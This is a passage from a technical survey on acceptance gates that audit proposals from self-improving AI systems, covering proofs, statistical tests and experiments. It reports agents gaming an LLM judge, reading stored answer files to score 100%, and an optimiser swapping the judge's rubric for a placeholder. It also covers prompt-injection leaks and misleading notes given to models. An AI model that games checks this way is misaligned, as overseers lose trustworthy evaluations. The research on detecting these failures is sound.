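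Replacing one rejection with another keeps the number of rejections the same. Deleting it, as in Goguen and Meseguer's definition, is a stricter test, because the behavior of the proposer and gate then also can't depend on how many rejections there were or when they happened. Garby and colleagues show that verdicts alone can leak a secret from CaMeL, a system that protects agents from malicious instructions. CaMeL tracks secret information within each run, but an ordinary retry loop outside the tracking can detect whether the security policy blocked the run. Each run leaks one bit, so enough repetitions leak the whole secret. A proposer that remembers its proposals and learns only whether each was accepted or rejected could slowly work out the gate's test in much the same way.

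In Wu and colleagues' OPT-Kraken, earlier repairs affect the last repair attempt only through whether they succeeded. The last attempt runs only if none of them did, and replacing one failed candidate with another would not change its input.

The insurer's gate can read the list of rejected hashes without weakening the separation, as long as the test always gives the same result on the same inputs. The list then only saves the gate from repeating a test whose result is known. The near-duplicate check in Zhang's trading loop could weaken the separation, because a rejected proposal can affect the decision on a different one. If such a check refused a £1,900 rule in May because it resembled March's £2,000 rule, the May rule might have passed had the March proposal been different.

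### How feedback breaks it

The strong form can fail within two steps if the proposer reads its rejections. The first run below is the earlier water-damage example. The second has the same rules and claims but a different March proposal.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| March proposal | Fast payment for water damage under £2,000 | Fast payment for thefts under £2,000 |
| March verdict | Rejected because it misroutes recurring leaks | Rejected because it misroutes thefts with no police report |
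| April proposal, after reading the rejection | The water rule, except for customers with a recent leak claim | The theft rule, except for thefts with no police report |
| April verdict | Accepted | Accepted |
| Rules in May | The original forty and the water rule | The original forty and the theft rule |

Neither March proposal changed the deployed rules, and the gate and the writer worked correctly in both runs. The two runs still have different rules in May because the April proposal depended on the rejected entry as well as on Aₜ and xₜ.

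The commit rule still guarantees that every deployed change passed the gate, whatever the proposer has read, provided that the writer is the only component able to change the rules. Feedback use and lineage reuse give up the strong guarantee, but both can keep this weaker one.

An auditor can check the weak form from the records of a single run by confirming that each version that went live had a passing verdict. The strong form also concerns what would have happened in a run that never took place, so logs alone cannot prove it. The insurer could test for a leak by rerunning April with a different March entry in the ledger and the same random draws. A change in the April proposal would reveal a leak, but a few matching results would not prove that none exists.

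Rushby's main subject is a related kind of policy, under which one domain may influence another only through an intermediary. The example is an encryption device, where messages may reach the network only through the encryption unit or through a bypass that carries their address headers. Similarly, under feedback use, a rejected proposal may influence the deployed rules only through a later proposal that passes the gate. These policies have proved hard to formalise. Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt was incorrect, and Rushby argues that a theorem in later work by Haigh and Young was also wrong. Rushby's report includes a computer-checked proof of the theorem that replaces it.

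### Proofs about rejected actions

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* proves the weak form for an architecture called Agentic Redux. Agents propose actions to a central program, the meta-agent, which alone can change the shared state. The meta-agent takes one proposal at a time, computes the state that would result, and checks that state against a list of invariants. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. If the meta-agent approves the $45,000 proposal first, the $60,000 proposal fails the budget invariant because it would bring total spending to $105,000.

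The meta-agent stops at the first invariant that fails, which determines whether it rejects the action or escalates it to a person. The paper's lemmas establish three facts about both outcomes:

- The domain state, the part of the system that the invariants protect, is the same after the decision as before it.
- The audit log gains exactly one entry, as it does after an approval. Nothing besides these three decisions adds to the log, and no step changes an existing entry.
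- The entry contains the action, the time, the decision and a "witness", which consists of the failed invariant's identifier and a message.

The first fact holds almost by definition, because the formal rules for rejecting and escalating both require the domain state to stay the same. The lemma adds a check of every other kind of step, which leaves approval as the only way to change the state. The paper's main theorem follows. If the initial state satisfies the invariants, so does every state the system can reach, whatever the agents propose.

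An action that violates three invariants gets only one witness, and checking the invariants in a different order could change the recorded reason or turn a rejection into an escalation. An auditor who counts the reasons for rejection therefore needs to know the order of the checks.

An escalated action can still take effect later. In the extended version of the architecture, the proposal joins a queue and the agents stop until an authorised person decides. That person may commit any state, including one that violates the invariants, so the main theorem then holds only if every state committed this way satisfies them. The log links the person's decision to the escalation and records whether the new state satisfies each invariant, so an auditor can find every override that violated one.

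None of these results amounts to the strong form. The paper proves that an agent, which cannot read the audit log, makes the same proposal in two states if the parts it can read are identical. But this result assumes that the language model gives identical replies, and a model that remembered a rejection might reply differently. The outer program that runs the agents also receives each verdict and can react to it. The main theorem avoids these difficulties because it covers every possible sequence of replies, including those from a model that has read the whole log.

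An insurer that wanted a similar theorem would have to change its gate. The invariants in Agentic Redux apply to the resulting state, but the gate in entry 47 compared the candidate with the current rules and allowed each group's accuracy to fall by up to 0.02 with each change. Ten accepted changes could therefore lower accuracy on tenants' claims from 0.88 to 0.68. If the gate also required at least 0.85 for tenants, every version it accepted would meet that minimum on the test data.

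*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) adds a comparison of this kind to a proof about collaborating agents. The system never commits a proposed state that fails its audit, but it keeps a record of the failure. When the system commits an intervention, quality must not fall on a matched set of audit cases. The proof allows that set to be empty, in which case the condition holds without any comparison.

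*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the strong form with a design that protects an agent's long-term memory. Text from web pages and tools enters the memory as untrusted, and a gate displays the exact value for a person or another model to confirm. Under one theorem, which resembles the weak form, every value that reaches a sensitive tool was typed by the user or confirmed for that tool. Another theorem covers two runs whose untrusted contents may differ completely. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both runs, the agent behaves identically.

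Jiang and colleagues checked both theorems in Lean, but the second does not cover two runs that differ in the rejected proposal. It applies only when the runs have matching displays. The gate must display a value before anyone can reject it, so runs with different rejected values have different displays.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof about a model of the software applies to the software only if the two match. Goguen and Meseguer wrote in 1982 that someone must verify the code against the design as well as the design against the policy. The model of the insurer's system has one writer and a proposer with two inputs. If the real system also had a forgotten administrator account or a shared memory folder, the proof would still hold for the model, but the model would no longer match the system.

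Garby and colleagues narrow this gap by proving their theorems about the same program that calls the language model. Attacks on an agent they built with that program still succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. This does not contradict the theorems, which restrict how information flows but do not guarantee that every attack will fail.

The proof can also contain mistakes. A language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the Agentic Redux proofs, and the paper's author found errors in earlier versions before judging the final ones sound. The lemmas about rejection are short enough for a reader to check by hand. Longer arguments, such as those about randomness and generated code, benefit more from a proof checker.

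Even a correct proof about correct code does not show that the gate's criteria are good. A gate that passes every proposal satisfies the weak form, and one that rejects every proposal satisfies both forms. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that change files. Its proofs of safe action need no unproved axioms, but people still have to write the conditions, such as that a file must be more than 30 days old. A proof can show that the agent obeyed this condition, but whether 30 days is long enough depends on how people use the files. Goguen and Meseguer divided the work into finding out what security a community needs, stating it formally, modelling the system, and proving that the model complies, and they considered only the last step purely mathematical.

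A proof also does not show that a rejection was wise. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates candidates that fail a requirement from those for which the evidence is inconclusive. A cautious system keeps its current version in both cases, but the paper recommends recording the difference in the log. An inconclusive candidate may be an improvement that the test was too small to detect. The paper's statistical guarantee limits the chance of accepting a bad candidate, but not the chance of rejecting a good one.

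## Studies of acceptance tests and why rejected proposals must be counted

A stricter acceptance test usually accepts fewer changes that harm the system but rejects more that would have improved it. In a study that counts only harmful acceptances, the strictest test will therefore score best, even if it rejects every change.

### Counting the attempts

If a gate passes a worthless proposal 5% of the time and the tests are independent, the chance that 20 worthless proposals all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This leaves the 64% chance mentioned earlier that at least one passes. An acceptance after 19 rejections is therefore much weaker evidence that a proposal is good than an acceptance on the first attempt.

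An auditor can use the number of rejections to interpret several acceptances too. On average, one of 20 worthless proposals would pass, so one acceptance and 19 rejections are about what a model with no good ideas would produce. Five acceptances and 15 rejections are much better evidence that some of the proposals are good, because five or more of 20 worthless proposals would pass only about 0.3% of the time. Even then, one of the five may well have passed by luck, and an auditor can't tell which from the count.

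The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests. With 20 proposals, each has to pass a test that a worthless rule would pass only 0.25% of the time. The chance that at least one worthless proposal passes is then at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent. The insurer's tests are not independent, because they all use the same 1,000 claims, so similar rules will tend to pass or fail together.

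The correction also makes the test reject more good rules. If test scores follow a normal distribution, a rule useful enough to pass the 5% test 80% of the time would pass the 0.25% test only about 37% of the time.

A milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted proposals that are worthless. It uses each proposal's p-value, the chance that a worthless proposal would score at least as well. With 20 proposals and a 5% limit, the best four can all pass if each has a p-value of 1% or less, while Bonferroni would require 0.25% or less from each.

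Both methods need the number of tests, but the insurer has to decide on the March proposal before it knows how many will follow. One solution is to set an error budget and count every test against it. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, do this with a gate called TRUST. In their main experiment, they planned 30 tests and set a budget of 0.30, allowing on average at most 30% of accepted updates to lower the true score by ten points or more. By default, each test gets an error level of 0.01 until the gate accepts something. The level then rises to 0.02, because one mistake makes up a smaller share of a longer list of acceptances. A rejected proposal uses up its part of the budget just as an accepted one does.

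A gate with such a budget needs a count of earlier proposals, but not their text or scores. Using the count is a small exception to audit-only retention. The strong guarantee still holds if someone replaces one rejected proposal with another, but not if someone deletes one. The full version of TRUST uses more than the count, since a language model reads feedback from earlier rounds and adjusts each candidate's share of the budget.

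### How a holdout wears out

Correcting for the number of tests isn't enough if each proposal depends on earlier results from the same data. Suppose the insurer makes 24 monthly proposals, and each reroutes a different four of the 1,000 claims in the holdout. Each rerouting is equally likely to fix a mistake or cause one, so the proposals have no value. If the gate accepts every proposal that raises the score, each proposal adds an average of 0.75 correctly routed claims to the holdout score. After two years, accuracy on the holdout will have risen from 0.90 to about 0.918, while accuracy on new claims will still be 0.90.

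In this example, the gate's decisions alone fit the rules to the holdout, even though the model receives no information about rejections. A proposer that adapts to information about the test can make this overfitting worse.

Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, separated the effect of selecting edits by score from the effect of letting the editing model see the problems used for scoring. Their loop edited a prompt for six kinds of maths problem, and a gate kept any edit that raised the score on 60 validation problems. After 100 decisions, the score had risen 4.6 percentage points more on those problems than on separate test problems, even though the editing model never saw the validation problems. When it did see them, the gap was 6.8 points, so selection alone accounted for about two thirds of it. With 240 validation problems, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero in either condition.

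In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) tested a gate that accepted every edit that raised the score on 40 reused problems. The experiment used small language models whose answers varied at random and a proposer with no large improvement to find. The gate accepted between 13 and 21 edits per run. On a separate set of 120 problems, 72% to 100% of the accepted edits brought no gain, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy by the end.

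Two 2015 papers provide much of the theory for protecting a holdout. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* places an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst can do anything with the training data, but can use the holdout only by asking the algorithm to check a hypothesis. The guarantee depends on the exchange between analyst and algorithm having a short description. A few bits of information about the holdout can lead to only a limited number of later hypotheses, so a correction for multiple testing can cover all of them.

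*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applied similar reasoning to machine learning competitions, where teams submit repeatedly and start to overfit the data behind the leaderboard. Organisers had tried rounding scores or limiting how often teams could submit. The Ladder algorithm instead reports a new best score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a sufficient margin, so teams learn nothing from small lucky gains. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) restricts the answers further, to yes or no, whereas the reusable holdout also releases estimated p-values.

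Hamm and Zhang's version of this argument fits a gate for proposals. Suppose the gate makes T decisions and accepts at most k proposals, and the proposer learns only which ones it accepted. There are then at most (T + 1)ᵏ possible histories. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accuracy estimate is within

ε = √[(k ln(T + 1) + ln(2KmT/δ)) / 2n]

of the true value, where n is the number of test cases in each of K categories and m is the number of versions the gate compares at each decision. For the insurer, take T = 24, k = 3, K = 1, m = 2, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The limit is then about 0.093, compared with 0.061 if the insurer collected 1,000 new claims for every decision. These are worst-case limits, which Hamm and Zhang themselves call loose, but both are far larger than the 0.01 gain in entry 47.

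The insurer meets the condition for this result under audit-only retention. Its proposer sees the deployed rules, which show past acceptances, and new claims, which contain no information about the holdout. The condition would still hold if the proposer saw its own rejected proposals marked only "rejected". It would not hold if the proposer were told that tenants' accuracy fell by 0.08, because that figure describes the holdout itself. So the detail in the feedback matters more than whether the proposer remembers its proposals.

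### Evidence as a bet

If an insurer checks a test every day and stops when the result looks good, it will eventually see a good result by luck, because results fluctuate. Tests based on betting avoid this problem, and PACE uses a simple one. The gate runs the current version and the candidate on the same problems and ignores any that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a capital of 1, and on each remaining problem it bets half of its current capital that the candidate gave the right answer. A win multiplies the capital by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.

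If the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected capital never exceeds 1. The capital then has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality (1939). If the chance were any higher, a gambler could stop on reaching 20 and expect to leave a fair game with more than the starting stake. The gate can therefore check the capital after every problem and accept the candidate as soon as the capital reaches 20, which can happen after eight straight wins.

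ZayxShawn checked whether the test would keep a useful change by giving the models a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. The keep-if-better gate accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no gain. PACE accepted only the useful one. When the instruction was milder, PACE gained 14 of the 18 points that removing it was worth.

PACE limits the error for each candidate, not for the whole run, so the calculation at the start of this section still applies to 20 worthless candidates that each have a 5% chance of passing. Qu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Propose, Don't Judge*, deal with this by making the required capital depend on the number of candidates. Their proposals are investment factors, which rank shares by how well they are expected to do. A fixed program, the referee, scores each factor by how well its ranking matches share returns on each trading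 day after the proposal.

The referee bets that this daily correlation, X, will be positive. It chooses a stake λ before the day begins and multiplies the factor's capital by 1 + λX at the end. Using only later days also keeps the holdout from becoming less reliable with reuse, since a proposer can't fit a factor to returns that don't exist yet. The insurer could similarly run a proposed rule in shadow mode on claims that customers file after the proposal.

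The referee has N = 2,000 slots and gives one to every candidate. With an error limit α of 5%, the first factor it admits needs a capital of N/α, or 40,000. The kth needs N/(kα), so ten factors can enter together if each has at least 4,000.

These bars keep the false discovery rate at or below 5%. When the referee admits k factors, each worthless one adds 1/k to the share of admitted factors that are worthless. To be admitted, that factor needed capital of at least N/(kα), so 1/k is at most α/N times its capital. A worthless factor's capital averages at most 1, so each of the N slots adds at most α/N to the expected share, and all N together add at most α, which is 5%.

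This works only if the count includes failed candidates. An expired candidate keeps its slot, and a near-copy of it needs a new one. If the operator deleted failed candidates and reused their slots, more than 2,000 candidates could be tested against thresholds set for 2,000. Qu and colleagues simulated a related trick, in which a proposer resubmitted failed factors under new names. Resubmitting led to extra false admissions with two weaker referees but none with this one.

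### What the betting referee achieved and cost

To test on real data, Qu and colleagues replayed about ten years of prices from the CSI 500, an index of 500 Chinese companies. They compared three proposers: a script that cycled through types of factor, a bandit algorithm that more often chose types with recent successes, and a language model. They also compared the betting referee with three weaker ones. The first ran an ordinary statistical test every day and admitted a factor the first time it passed. The second lowered the required capital as a factor aged, and the third admitted every factor after 126 trading days. The table gives the average number of false admissions per seven- to ten-year campaign.

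| Referee | Script | Bandit | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting referee | 11.7 | 9.4 | 11.7 |
| Daily test | 86.2 | 38.4 | 37.4 |
| Falling threshold | 105.2 | 51.0 | 43.5 |
| No test | 196.0 | 189.8 | 78.0 |

The language model made far fewer false proposals than the script when the referee was weak, but no proposer with a weak referee came close to the betting referee's results.

A false admission here means a factor whose average daily correlation was below 0.015, which the paper sets as the minimum worth trading on. The 5% guarantee concerns factors with no predictive value, so 11.7 false admissions do not contradict it. The calculation also includes the days when the referee was still deciding, which favours a slow referee. When Qu and colleagues counted only the days after admission, the betting referee's figure with the script rose from 11.7 to 17.6, still five to eleven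 times lower than the others.

Much of the benefit came from waiting and correcting for the number of tests. Qu and colleagues also simulated a patient investor who tests each factor once, after 500 days, and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This investor admitted 16.4 false factors, compared with the referee's 11.7. With a wider range of factor types, many of them slightly useful, the gap widened, with 41.4 for the investor and 9.8 for the referee. Unlike the single test, the betting method lets the referee check the result on any day and admit strong factors early.

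The acceptance test took a median of about 500 trading days, or two years, to admit a useful factor. The portfolio of admitted factors had a Sharpe ratio of 0.33 to 0.50 after trading costs, compared with 0.59 to 0.77 for the portfolio that admitted every factor. The ungated portfolio was earning returns while the other was still empty. It also held many momentum factors, which bet that recent winners will keep rising. In this market, those factors earned returns only when held for a month or more. The test judged one-day predictions, which didn't match what the investor wanted, so it nearly always rejected them. The patient investor waited just as long and reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.59 to 0.65, so waiting cannot explain the whole loss.

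### Losses hidden by an average

The choice of what to measure also matters when the average improves but one group does worse, as tenants did in entry 47. In Hamm and Zhang's prompt-editing loop, 66 of 100 proposals raised the average score but lowered the score on at least one kind of problem by more than five points. They deliberately chose problems that conflicted in this way, so the rate may well be lower elsewhere.

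In their model, TAME, a gate has four settings: how far any category may fall, the level that fall is measured from, how much the average must rise, and which data the gate uses. The second setting, the anchor, was important. Two gates that checked only the average each ran 15 times, and in 13 of the 30 runs they deployed a prompt that left some category more than 20 points below its starting level. In one run, a single edit raised the average from 0.39 to 0.61 while geometry fell from 0.29 to 0.08. Later edits repaired all 13 losses, so a test of the final prompts would have missed them, even though an insurer would have misrouted customers' claims in the meantime.

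Two other gates compared each category with its starting level or with the best level it had reached. Neither lost a category in this way in any of 30 runs. A gate that compared categories only with the current version also avoided such losses in 15 runs, but it accepted only about four edits per run. In longer simulations with strong conflict between categories, it lost a category in 20% to 58% of runs because small permitted losses added up. The insurer's present rule also allows small losses to add up.

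This protection reduced the improvement. The gain on the test problems was 0.44 with the simplest average-only gate, 0.37 with the gate that used the starting level, and 0.34 with the one that used the best level.

A margin, the minimum rise in the average that the gate requires, protects against a different problem. Hamm and Zhang started from a prompt that already scored 0.78, so few real improvements remained, and ran each setting ten times. They set the margin in standard errors, which measure how much the estimated gain varies by chance.

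| Required margin | Edits accepted | Accepted edits with no test gain | Runs in which the average fell by over 0.02 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 54 | 7 of 10 | 0.037 |
| 1 standard error | 39 | 9 | 0 of 10 | 0.034 |
| 2 standard errors | 12 | 4 | 0 of 10 | 0.013 |

The smaller margin removed most of the worthless edits and lost almost none of the gain. The larger one lost nearly two thirds of the gain, and two of its ten runs accepted nothing. The paper's formal guarantee requires an even larger margin, 0.19 with 100 test items per category. At that margin, the gate accepted one edit in total across 18,000 simulated runs.

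Some harm falls outside the categories a test covers. *When Should Agents Remember?* looks for such harm with "falsification probes", cases chosen to show where a lesson might not apply. An agent can keep a lesson only if the lesson raises the score on the intended cases by at least three points, fails at most 5% of these probes, and averages at most one point of damage on tasks the agent could already do.

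This gate accepted 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had met the improvement requirement. Those lessons failed an average of 22.8% of the falsification probes, compared with 1.3% for the accepted ones. Removing the probes raised the share of accepted lessons that did harm from 3.6% to 10.6% and lowered success on a set of web tasks from 39.8% to 37.4%. Rejecting apparently useful lessons therefore improved overall performance in this case. Rejected lessons stay out of the agent's searchable memory.

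### Fixed checks and model judges

A gate can also use a language model to judge proposals. *When Should Agents Remember?* tried this in place of its usual gate, and success fell from 39.8% to 36.7% on the web tasks and from 78.8% to 74.1% on a set of tasks using everyday apps.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* gives examples of misleading test scores. One optimiser filled its explanations with terms that the judge favoured. The pass rate for its reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but it found no more real defects. In another test, agents opened stored files that contained the expected answers and scored 100% on 47 cases. Without access to those files, they scored 68.1%. The developers noticed because one case had an absurd expected answer that the agents could not have reached by honest analysis. They now add such cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

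They also tried to improve a judge of code quality by rewriting its instructions. Four rounds of clearer definitions and stricter rules did not raise its agreement with reference scores above the original 46.3%. Agreement rose to 51.9% when they made the judge write its reasons before its score. Most of the reference scores came from another model that the developers had tuned to match human reviewers, so these percentages only partly measure agreement with people.

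These failures are a good reason to let fixed checks overrule a model judge, as this system does, but fixed code also caused some of them. In an early version, the optimiser replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so a program filled in a 3 for every quality. The 3s happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real scores were, so the system promoted the placeholder.

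Tests written as fixed code also rejected good work. One good change made an agent return its findings as a list, and the scoring program crashed because it expected another format. Depending on the setup, the crash either stopped the process or led to a score of zero and restored the old prompt. Another check failed correct answers because they left out standard wording. The ledger would record these cases as rejections, and an auditor would need the candidate's actual output to discover that the test was at fault.

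Of the 13 rejections and reversals in the paper's log, six followed a fall in the measured pass rate. Of the other seven, three were for instructions to read files or run commands, two for too many examples, one for the placeholder and one for passing an impossible case. The evidence comes from single runs on test sets of 9 to 100 cases, and the paper includes no comparison with the same system without fixed checks.

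In *Securing quantum error correction against misleading advice from AI agents*, Özgüler (2026) made a more direct comparison in simulation. Quantum computers need regular corrections because noise disturbs their stored information. In the main experiment, noise rotated the stored state slightly in one of two directions. Routine measurements looked the same for both, but an extra calibration measurement could reveal the direction. Correcting for the right direction reduced the error from 13.2% to less than 0.1%, but correcting for the wrong one raised it to 41.4%.

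Özgüler compared three gates for deciding whether to accept a language model's recommendation, using 12 cases in which the model recommended a correction. The first, "authorization alone", accepted a recommendation without checking whether it would help. The second, an evidence check, accepted it only if the calibration showed an improvement after accounting for measurement error. The third and strictest gate also accounted for changes in the noise since the calibration.

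| Situation | Effect of the 12 proposals | Accepted on authorization alone | Accepted by evidence check | Accepted by evidence and timing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | All helpful | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Misleading note to the model | All harmful | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise reverses after calibration | All harmful | 12 | 10 | 8 |

The checks stopped every harmful proposal that the misleading note caused, but they also stopped two or four helpful ones when the advice was honest. Both checks failed when the noise suddenly reversed, because they relied on the calibration still being roughly correct. The insurer's gate rests on a similar assumption when it tests a rule on old claims.

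A simple program that always chose the option with the best calibration result did at least as well as the language model. It ignored the misleading note, so it made 12, 10 and 8 helpful changes under the three gates even when the model's advice was harmful. When the noise reversed, it made as many harmful changes as the model. The task didn't need a language model, but the comparison still shows what a gate can do when someone has manipulated the proposer.

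### Useful changes refused

Özgüler could count refusals of helpful proposals because the simulation also calculated what each rejected proposal would have done. After a short delay, the strictest gate refused all 12 helpful proposals because its formula greatly overestimated how much harm the changing noise could do. A log of those refusals alone might have made the gate look careful. A more accurate formula let it accept all 12 without accepting any harmful ones, as long as the noise changed no faster than expected.

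In their study of TRUST, Gao and colleagues measured how often acceptance tests reject real improvements and how often they accept changes that are not improvements. The study covered three sets of tasks and two language models. A gate that accepted any candidate with a higher score accepted between 38% and 60% of the real improvements, but 45.6% of the changes it accepted were not improvements. TRUST reduced that figure to 2.8%, but accepted only 11% to 21% of the real improvements. The researchers used 300 test examples per task to identify real improvements, so chance will have affected some of these labels.

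TRUST nevertheless finished slightly ahead, with an average gain of 24.8 points against about 23.6 for the less strict gate. Refusing a useful change does less harm when the proposer can suggest another in the next round, whereas an accepted mistake stays in the system until a later change repairs it. Two other gates, which limited the chance of accepting even one harmful change over a whole run, were too cautious. In 30 runs each, one accepted nothing and the other accepted three changes.

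The other studies provide less direct evidence. PACE plants one improvement known to be useful and checks whether the gate keeps it, while TAME measures the total gain lost with stricter gates. Qu and colleagues report delays and lost returns. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes useful changes that its tests rejected but does not count them, and *When Should Agents Remember?* does not report how many rejected lessons would have helped.

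An insurer can refuse fewer useful changes by collecting better evidence on the cases where the old and new versions disagree. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the fact that two versions can differ in accuracy only on those cases. If a new rule changes the route of four claims in 1,000, accuracy on the 1,000 claims can't fall by more than 0.4 percentage points, and the insurer can establish this without knowing the right answers. A larger change needs expert labels, but only for a sample of the claims where the versions disagree.

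Balachandran tested this method, called DISCERN, on hundreds of pairs of old and updated models. It detected 651 of 660 cases in which the update reduced accuracy by at least two points, and raised no false alarms in 2,406 cases where the update was harmless. At a tolerance of one point, 56% of the acceptable updates needed no labels at all. Those with more disagreement needed a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when the labels came from all cases. The method can also divide one error budget among any number of updates, so the guarantee covers the system's whole life. For each update, it records the tolerance, the result, the labels used and when the test stopped, and an outsider can recalculate the result from the log.

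An overall limit would have missed the tenants' loss in entry 47, but DISCERN can also check groups separately. In a smaller test, it found 89% of the losses that Balachandran had introduced in particular groups. It does not cover open-ended text that needs a judge, and its guarantee assumes that the incoming cases stay similar. Under sudden artificial changes, its estimates missed the true value in 15.9% of runs, against an intended maximum of 5%. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases reduced the miss rate to 6.5%.

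Outside a simulation, nobody knows for certain how a rejected change would have performed, but auditors can estimate it if the ledger stores the exact candidate. Each year, the insurer's auditors could take a random sample of rejected rules and run them on claims that arrived after the rules were rejected. If many of the rules would have helped, the gate is probably too strict or is measuring the wrong thing. If the insurer then relaxed the gate's limits, the rejected proposals would have influenced the gate, so the insurer should record the new limits in the ledger along with the retests that led to them.

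## Experiments on learning from rejected proposals

Only a few experiments help to measure what a proposer loses under audit-only retention, when it cannot read its rejected proposals.

### A loop that reads its own rejections

In *SkillOpt*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a loop that shows rejected changes to the proposer, then measured how the loop performed without showing them. The deployed artifact is a skill file, a short document of instructions that an AI agent reads before each task. One language model, the target, carries out the tasks with fixed weights, and a second, the optimiser, proposes edits to the file. The researchers divide the tasks into a training set that the optimiser learns from, a selection set for the gate, and a test set for the final score.

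Each step of the loop works like this:

1. The target attempts a batch of training tasks, 40 by default, using the current file.
2. The optimiser reads the successes and failures in groups of eight and suggests passages to add, delete or replace.
3. It merges and ranks these suggestions and keeps at most four. The limit falls to two as the run goes on.
4. A program applies the edits to a copy of the file, and the target attempts the selection tasks with that copy.
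5. The copy replaces the current file only if its score is strictly higher, so a tie counts as a rejection.

Small edits keep each version close to the one before, so a lesson from an earlier failure probably still applies to the current file. Rejecting ties stops the file from changing without a measured gain. An edit that scores higher by chance can still be accepted, as happened in ZayxShawn's tests of keep-if-better gates, but this gate accepted only one to four updates in each of six runs.

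After a rejection, a program adds the attempted edits to a buffer, along with the fall in score they caused and the failures seen during training. The optimiser reads the buffer at later steps in the same epoch (one pass through the training tasks). A default run has four epochs, and the program empties the buffer at the start of each.

The optimiser also keeps notes from one epoch to the next on the kinds of edit that tend to help or do harm, which the paper calls a "meta skill". According to the paper, these notes cover rejected edits, but the printed prompt for writing them includes only two versions of the skill file, a comparison of their results and the previous notes. The target never reads the notes or the buffer, and neither is deployed with the finished file. SkillOpt therefore provides the weak guarantee, that every deployed change passed the gate, but not the strong one.

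The buffer and the notes would be of little use to an auditor. For inspection, SkillOpt saves a separate report at each step that lists whether the program applied or skipped each edit, so people can trace every change in the final file. This report remains after the epoch ends, but the paper doesn't mention it including hypotheses or reasons for rejection, so it holds less than the insurer's ledger.

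Yang and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to find out what each contributes, with GPT-5.5 as both target and optimiser. The scores are percentages on the test set.

| Version | Search questions | Spreadsheets | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87.1 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| Without the buffer | 85.5 | 72.9 | 58.9 |
| Without the private notes | 85.1 | 75.7 | 58.1 |

Removing the buffer lowered the scores by 1.6, 4.6 and 2.4 points. The paper gives one score for each version, with no repeated runs or confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell how much of this is chance. A separate comparison of edit limits offers one clue. Its row for a limit of four should describe the same system as the first row above, but the mathematics score there is 56.5 instead of 61.3. This 4.8-point difference is twice the buffer's apparent benefit in mathematics.

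The mathematics benchmark also has only 35 training questions per epoch, and the batch size is at least 40, so a single step may use up the whole epoch. If it does, the program empties the buffer before the optimiser reads it, and the buffer cannot have caused the 2.4-point difference (about three test questions). The spreadsheet result is the best evidence that reading rejected edits helps. All three differences favour the buffer, but that would happen one time in eight if the buffer had no effect.

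With no skill file, GPT-5.5 scored 77.7, 41.8 and 37.6 on the three benchmarks. The version without the buffer made 83% to 90% of the full system's gains over those scores. Most of the improvement came from reading new training failures and testing each edit. This version still had its private notes, however, so it was not a strict audit-only system.

### Why models repeat rejected proposals

One reason to show a proposer its rejections is to stop it from wasting time on them again. *Visible but Not Avoided* measured how well this works for three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters (Gemma-4, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-VL). Each model tried to improve an agent that operates phone apps from screenshots. At each of 30 iterations, it chose one of 40 ready-made edits, such as enlarging the labels on the screen or telling the agent to double-check its answer. Because every edit had a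 fixed name, the researchers could identify repeats exactly.

A program kept an edit if the agent's accuracy on 60 tasks rose by more than two percentage points. Whatever the result, the history then showed the edit, whether the program had kept it, the new accuracy, and two tasks the agent had failed. Each model ran 12 loops, making 36 in all. The loops differed in the wording of the 40 edits, the random seed, and whether the model saw the full history or only the last eight entries.

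The models often proposed an edit that the loop had already tested on the same current version. Repeats made up 28% of valid iterations for Qwen, 32% for Gemma and 63% for Mistral. The program stored every result, so a repeat used an iteration without producing new information. At Mistral's rate, an insurer that asks for one rule a month would get seven or eight repeats a year.

The researchers also ran a simpler test, which would have missed the problem. They showed each model a prepared list of rejected edits, most of them picked at random, and asked for a new edit. Gemma and Qwen never chose a rejected edit in 60 attempts each, and Mistral did so five times. In the loops, the models chose edits they could see had been rejected more often, by 32 percentage points on average. A loop's rejected edits are ones the model itself chose earlier, and it tends to keep preferring them. When the researchers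 deleted the history, all three models still picked those edits more often than chance.

Raw repeat rates can mislead, because a model has more opportunities to repeat itself as rejections pile up. The paper therefore compares each model with one that chooses at random. Suppose the gate has already rejected 8 of the 40 available edits. A random choice would land on one of them 20% of the time, so a model that does so 35% of the time is favouring rejected edits. The comparison uses odds:

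- The model's odds of repeating are 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54.
- The odds for a random choice are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25.
- The ratio is about 2.15, and its natural logarithm is about 0.77.

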